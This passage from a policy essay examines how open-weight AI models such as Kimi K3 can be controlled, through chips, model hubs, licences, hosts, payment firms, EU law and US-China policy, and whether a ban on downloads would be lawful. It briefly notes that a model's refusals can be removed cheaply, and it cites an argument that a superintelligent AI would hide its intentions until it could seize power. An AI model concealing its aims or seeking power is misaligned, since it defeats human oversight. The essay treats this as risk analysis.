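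A better test is to deliberately retrain the model for harm and compare the result with what already exists, because open models have to be judged by what people can turn them into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as necessary for any worst-case assessment. OpenAI did it with gpt-oss and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is reassuring, but it covers one model from 2025, tested by its own developer, and the strongest open models are now much more capable.

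### Which defences could adapt

Nobody can recall released models, so the remaining option is to strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past. Özcan and colleagues suggest that companies that make DNA to order should screen requests more strictly, and that the operators of power grids and nuclear plants should improve their cybersecurity. They also want specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to tell AI safety institutes which threats to test for, and the institutes to warn those bodies when models gain new abilities.

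These measures face the same obstacles as the internet's upgrades. A power company that secures its own network is safer immediately, whatever other companies do, just as a website that adopted HTTPS was. Its main obstacle is a shortage of money and skilled staff, so cheap tools could help a great deal, including AI models that find flaws before attackers do.

DNA screening is more like DNSSEC. A company that screens its orders pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers, while everybody benefits. An attacker also needs only one supplier that does not screen, so screening probably has to be legally required in every country with a supplier. The rule that helped HTTPS spread covered only American federal websites, but it could work because each site's compliance was useful by itself.

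Abusive imagery is even harder to protect against, because victims have nothing they can upgrade to protect themselves. Websites can remove the pictures and the police can prosecute, but only after somebody has made them.

Adaptation also has to happen quickly. HTTPS took 17 years to go from a standard to the default on half of the most popular websites. Open models have been matching the abilities of closed ones within months, so a defence that depends on thousands of organisations acting would have to spread far faster than HTTPS did, or start before a dangerous ability exists.

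### Whether a small disaster would come first

Scott Alexander doubts governments will prepare in advance, but thinks they will usually act in time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he argues that politicians would much rather react to a disaster than prepare for one, and gives the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face incident as examples. Because people who worry about AI have limited influence, he would have them use it only on dangers where waiting for the first visible harm would be too late.

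He counts a superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power as such a danger, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready, but he doesn't count criminals who use open models to break into computers. He expects the break-ins to lead to billions of dollars of damage, lawsuits against companies with poor security, and then a panic in which governments ban open weights, but he expects the internet to survive. He also allows that defenders using AI might hold off the attackers, in which case no ban would be needed.

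Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Familiar weapons such as anthrax and ricin are also hard to use on a large scale. AI will make an attack twice as effective before it makes one 1,000 times as effective. He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would make the government act.

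The internet's history gives Alexander's premise only partial support. The Morris worm of 1988 changed how people thought about security, but the Love Bug, Code Red and Mydoom still cost billions of dollars to deal with between 2000 and 2004. HTTPS would not have stopped them, but they show that expensive incidents don't always lead to a thorough repair. Alexander could reply that nobody could order millions of internet users to upgrade, whereas only a few organisations publish the strongest open models. But many of those organisations are Chinese, so an American ban would depend partly on China's cooperation.

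Governments may also react to the wrong thing. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, MacCarthy reported that the US government's new voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. He attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group. The signatories of the July letter would presumably fight a ban even after a small disaster, though they would find it harder.

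Alexander admits the most important exception. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while AI makes attacks somewhat more effective but not yet 1,000 times as effective. There would then be no small disaster to serve as a warning.

It is possible to estimate roughly how likely this is. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If AI-assisted attempts happen at random at an average rate of r per year, and the nine doublings take T years, then

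chance of no warning = e^(−rT)

Suppose effectiveness doubles every four months, so that T is three years. With one attempt every two years, the chance of no warning is about 22%. With one attempt a year, it is about 5%. If effectiveness doubles every two months, T is a year and a half, and one attempt every two years leaves a 47% chance of no warning. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on how fast effectiveness grows and how often attempts occur, and nobody knows either rate.

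Alexander replies that he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, which is plausible, since an easier crime should tempt more people. He also thinks hacking alone will alarm governments enough. That is less certain, because a government worried about hacking might restrict only models that are good at it.

The exception is also somewhat wider than he allows, because a ban would not affect copies that people already have. That would hardly matter if governments acted while every published model was only slightly dangerous. But attackers take time to prepare, and investigators take time to discover which model they used. If effectiveness doubled every four months and an attack came a year after the attacker downloaded a model, the newest open models would be eight times as effective as the one used in the attack, and people would already have copies of them.

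## Which control points remain, and what they can stop

Nobody can change or withdraw a model on someone else's computer. But most people who use a large open model depend on companies to supply it, run it or take payment for it, and any of those companies can refuse. A government can also order them to refuse. How much control this leaves depends on what the user is trying to do.

David Clark, one of the internet's designers, proposed a way to do this in *Control point analysis* (Clark, 2012). He asked who can directly control how the internet works, what options they actually have, and how other people can influence them. His method is to list the steps a task requires, then ask who could block each step and how a user might get round the block. To read a web page, for example, someone needs an internet connection, the numerical address for the site's name, and a server that answers. If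 a provider refuses the connection, the reader may find another provider. If whoever runs the directory of site names removes the site's name, the reader can type in the address. If the server's owner deletes the page, the reader can see it only if someone kept a copy.

Governments can pass laws, choose what to buy and fund research. Clark pointed out that these powers shape the internet only indirectly, by influencing the companies and people who shape it directly. Clark (2017) added in *Designs for an Internet* that each party has different tools and can weaken the tools of others. When users encrypt their traffic, a network operator can no longer pick out what it objects to. In the extreme case, it has to carry everything, block everything encrypted or turn the customer away.

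Publishing weights similarly makes a government's tools less precise. An official can stop one criminal from downloading a model only by restricting it for everybody.

Suppose a food-delivery company wants to answer customers' questions with Kimi K3. DoorDash's co-founder has said the company sends some internal tasks to Kimi, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Before the delivery company can start, Moonshot has to obtain chips, train the model and publish it. A website has to distribute the files, under a licence that allows this use, and someone has to run the model on a cluster of accelerators. The delivery company also has to take payments, satisfy its business customers and obey the law wherever it operates.

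### Chips

Nvidia supplies most of the chips that developers use to train the strongest models, and the US government decides which of them it may sell to China. Training takes far more chips than running a finished model. Suppose that a training run needs 10^25 calculations and that each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. The run takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

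or about 290,000 chip-days. A developer with 10,000 of these chips would need a month. Hyperstack, by contrast, ran K3 on 32 accelerators. Export controls can therefore delay the next model a good deal, but they hardly affect who can run the current one.

Export controls have so far slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but developers can compensate with more efficient algorithms, as DeepSeek did. Some chips also get past the controls. In July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The smuggling network that Gomes describes moved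 at least $160 million worth of chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to finish the training run above in two months.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a Commerce Department rule has closed part of this route since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department license remote access itself. An article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI when people all over the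 world are adapting published models.

### The decision to publish

A developer has more control over a model before publishing its weights than anyone has afterward. Meta used this control when it launched Muse Spark as a closed product and waited six months to publish a version of it. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, the delivery company could have used the model only by buying access on Moonshot's terms.

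Withholding weights works for one model at a time, and only if the developer can keep them secret. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Even without a leak, a rival can defeat the purpose by publishing a model that is just as good.

### The hub and the licence

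Most people get open models from Hugging Face, which can delete a model or make users register before downloading it. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a researcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but copies stayed available on the Internet Archive. A similar ban on K3 would inconvenience the delivery company, whose security staff would be reluctant to install files from an unfamiliar site.

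At least one company, DoorDash, already uses a partial remedy for that. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file, much like the checksum in Saltzer and colleagues' example, except that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If Moonshot announces the correct hash, DoorDash can download K3 from anywhere and know whether someone has altered it. The secure format matters because some older formats can run hidden programs when a user opens the file. Neither check would reveal a fault that Moonshot itself had trained into the model.

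In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has little commercial reason to remove those models. But it needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, which gives officials something to bargain with if they want a model taken down. They would have much less influence over ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Alibaba runs.

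Whoever publishes a model also sets its licence. Some licences, including DeepSeek's for R1, allow almost anything. Others place conditions on big companies. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which in practice meant Meta's largest competitors. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 lets large companies use the model commercially, but those with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name prominently.

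Licences work on businesses because businesses have lawyers and can be sued. In 2024 Meta refused to license the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images to companies based in the European Union. European companies could still copy the files, but few large ones would build a product on software they had no right to use. Meta's terms are unlikely to deter a fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law.

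### The companies that run the model

The delivery company could buy its own accelerators or rent them by the hour, but the easiest choice is to pay an inference provider, a company that runs K3 and charges for the model's answers. Airbnb uses its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to its statement to Reuters. An inference provider can see requests, refuse customers and add filters, so it has nearly the same powers as the developer of a closed model.

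This control can work quickly on closed models. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched it off for every customer, and nobody else was running it. Neither the owner of an open model nor any single host can do that. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter in 2025, so a customer rejected by one could try fifteen others. A government could order every host in its territory to drop a model, but it would need help from other governments to stop hosts elsewhere.

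Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, wrote that if the biggest cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, "this will just drive startups to sketchier providers". The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him predicting that officials will instead create just enough uncertainty to put off banks, hospitals and other regulated companies. Those customers are already the most likely to keep records and obey the rules.

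Running K3 without a host takes a lot of work upfront, but it makes the company's use of the model harder to see. Uren notes that OpenRouter's billing records cannot include models that people run on private machines. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Congressional investigators warned that such figures could "drastically understate" how widely American companies use Chinese models. That makes it harder for a regulator to know which companies to pressure.

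### Payment firms and buyers

A business that sells to the public usually has to accept cards, so payment firms can impose rules on it that no law requires. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because of the explicit images people were making there. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people after pressure from payment firms, 404 Media reported. The ban probably reduced casual abuse, since Civitai was the best-known place to find these models. But in July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded copies.

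Payment firms have little reason to interfere with the delivery company, because selling meals is uncontroversial. They also cannot do much about a model whose owner shares it for free and takes no payments.

Government departments can refuse to buy products that use certain models. The US Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A wider ban could also affect many private companies, since firms that want federal contracts may find it simpler to avoid Chinese models altogether. The delivery company would be affected if it supplied meals to military bases.

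Such bans are hard to apply consistently. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology. It is also unclear when an adapted model stops being Chinese. Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. A ban on Chinese models under their original names would miss Composer 2, and a ban that included every model derived from them would require investigators to trace weights that a company may have altered and renamed.

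### What European law exempts

The European Union's AI Act regulates developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

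The European Commission reads "open-source" narrowly. Its 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict users above a certain size or allow only non-commercial use, so the 700-million-user condition in Meta's licence would disqualify Llama. More importantly, the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also classify smaller models this way. Developers of these models have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they publish the weights.

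A common estimate of training compute is

calculations = 6 × weights in use per token × tokens of training text

K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Training after the main run also counts. The strongest open models are therefore likely to lose the exemption, which seems sensible, but an efficient developer can still build a capable model below the threshold.

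The Act says much less about people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts a model takes on its developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing K3's trained refusals would take a tiny fraction of that. The person who did it might still be breaking other laws, but would not have the testing duties that Moonshot might have.

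Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which is a real power over closed models. With an open model, such a request could get the official files removed from a website, but the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

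### The American and Chinese dispute in 2026

The US government's first major intervention of 2026 was the June directive on Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department treated giving any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States, as an export requiring a licence. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. It is not obvious that using a model on an American server counts as an export, but the order took effect almost at once. Khawam argues that export controls can also reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

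Officials again considered restricting Chinese open models after K3 appeared in July. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had drafted rules on these models as early as summer 2025, but that advisers who preferred light regulation had blocked them. The new proposals included a sanctions list, security warnings, and security requirements and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The New York Times also reported proposals for a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

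Technology companies objected, and the administration dropped these ideas for the time being. It decided instead to help American models compete. A visit to Washington by China's leader, Xi Jinping, planned for September, may also have been a factor. Industry officials had not expected tough measures before then.

On 4 August the White House told the leading AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new testing programme, The Straits Times reported. President Trump ordered the programme in June. The government asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily and can examine each one for up to 30 days before release. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed American reports that the programme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that officials might later review an open model that made a sudden advance.

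If the aim is safety, exempting open models from the tests is close to backwards, because a company can correct a closed model after release, while tests of an open model matter most before anyone has a copy. The exemption makes more sense as diplomacy or industrial policy. The White House could not expect Moonshot to volunteer for American tests, and testing only American open models would have helped their Chinese competitors. But the exemption left the United States without the kind of review Amodei had asked for.

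Congress has since considered a wide variety of bills:

- In August two senators introduced four bipartisan bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).
- In early September a bill advanced that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported.
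- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with a Republican. It would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models while generally letting states go further.

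Of the four proposals, only the power to block unsafe models could stop a dangerous American model before publication, so it would matter most for open weights if it applied to them. It would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model on a Chinese website.

Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, also spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models. On 20 November they made 12 recommendations. They want to ban these models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Uren thought their account of the specific security risks was "a bit handwavy", because it amounted to a warning that some risks might be hard to detect, which is true of any AI system. He was more impressed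 by their argument that the United States needs good open models of its own. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, so companies will keep using Chinese models until they have a better alternative.

Three people told Reuters in November that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A company with a well-known brand might switch models to avoid embarrassment. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support, and noted that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

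Chip controls have the best prospects in Congress. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff. Pressure grew in November because of a scandal over the relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to put stricter controls into the annual defence bill. As of 23 November, the proposed Senate amendment included a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips, but the version the House had passed did not include anything comparable. Bills that do not pass by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

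Sharma wrote that Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of China's best model weights. The Chinese government has direct power over Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek because they are based in China, so keeping their best models at home would probably reduce American use of future Chinese models more than anything Washington has proposed. China would also lose much of the influence that Sharma thinks it gains by giving models away. The delivery company could still use the K3 files it already had.

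### Whether the United States could ban a download

Most of these proposals are aimed at companies. A law against downloading certain weights would reach individuals too, but American law makes that difficult.

Export law is poorly suited to the job because it controls what leaves the country, and Chinese weights are coming in. It also generally exempts published information. When the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of some closed models in January 2025, it excluded models with published weights. An article in Just Security argues that applying export controls to American open models would force developers to check the identity of their users. That would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

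The president can restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency, but Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from that power. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, largely because of this exemption. To restrict model weights under this power, the government would have to argue that they are closer to a machine than to a book or a film, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

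Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated encryption code as speech and ruled that the government could not require a licence before its author published it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

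Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than code that programmers write and others can read, because training produces weights and nobody can read an opinion in them. Courts also allow some restrictions on what code does, even when they accept that it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A law against one model that demonstrably helped people make biological weapons might well survive on similar grounds.

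A ban on all Chinese models would be harder to defend. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, but the Court relied on the government's fear that China would collect Americans' data. A model that someone runs on their own computer does not need to send data to China. The government could instead cite the risk of hidden faults, but it would need better evidence of them than the House investigators have produced.

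Even a lawful ban might have little effect on a private copy of a model. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and, a few weeks later, updates to it. People could legally keep using the software, but it would soon become much less effective without updates, so they had a strong reason to switch. A model without updates keeps working as well as it did when it was downloaded, so a similar ban would give its users less reason to stop.

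### Companies, new models and old copies

The control points affect some users much more than others. Together they are a strong check on the delivery company, because it has a name, an address and customers. Someone who wants to use a copy of a small model for fraud can avoid nearly all of them.

| Control point | Company offering a service | Developer's next model | Person with a private copy |
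|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weak, because running a model takes few | Strong, though smuggling and renting weaken it | None for small models |
| Decision to publish | None once the weights are out | Very strong | None |
| Model hub | Moderate | Moderate, because other sites can host it | None |
| Licence | Strong for large companies | None | Very weak |
| Hosts and cloud companies | Strong, unless it runs the model itself | Weak | None, unless the person rents machines |
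| Payment firms | Strong if it sells something they dislike | Weak | None |
| Government procurement | Strong for contractors | Weak, through lower demand | None |
| EU law on developers | Weak | Strong if the developer wants European customers | Very weak |

Similarly, the internet's intermediaries were good at controlling businesses that needed the public, such as the offshore casinos, but bad at removing information that people had already copied. After WikiLeaks published secret American documents in 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it, which by its own account cost it most of its income. But the documents had quickly moved to servers overseas, and Choucri and Clark, in *Who controls cyberspace?*, thought this meant that nobody was ever likely to suppress them.

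Blocking information in the middle of a network can also do unintended damage. Choucri and Clark describe how Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube at home temporarily disrupted it around the world. A government that blocked Hugging Face to stop one model would likewise cut off millions of harmless ones, including those that defenders use.

Officials have more control over AI than over the internet in one respect, because they can identify the few organisations able to train a model like K3 long before those organisations publish anything. They have less control over existing copies, because a private copy of a model can keep producing new material for its owner without any outside contact, whereas a stolen document does no harm until somebody distributes it.

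K3's size also gives hosts and cloud companies some temporary power over individuals, because a criminal without a cluster has to rent one to run it. A stolen payment card may hide the criminal's name, but renting is still more of an obstacle than anyone faces with a small model. The obstacle will last only until a model that fits on one graphics card can do the same work, which will take about half a year if the recent pattern continues.
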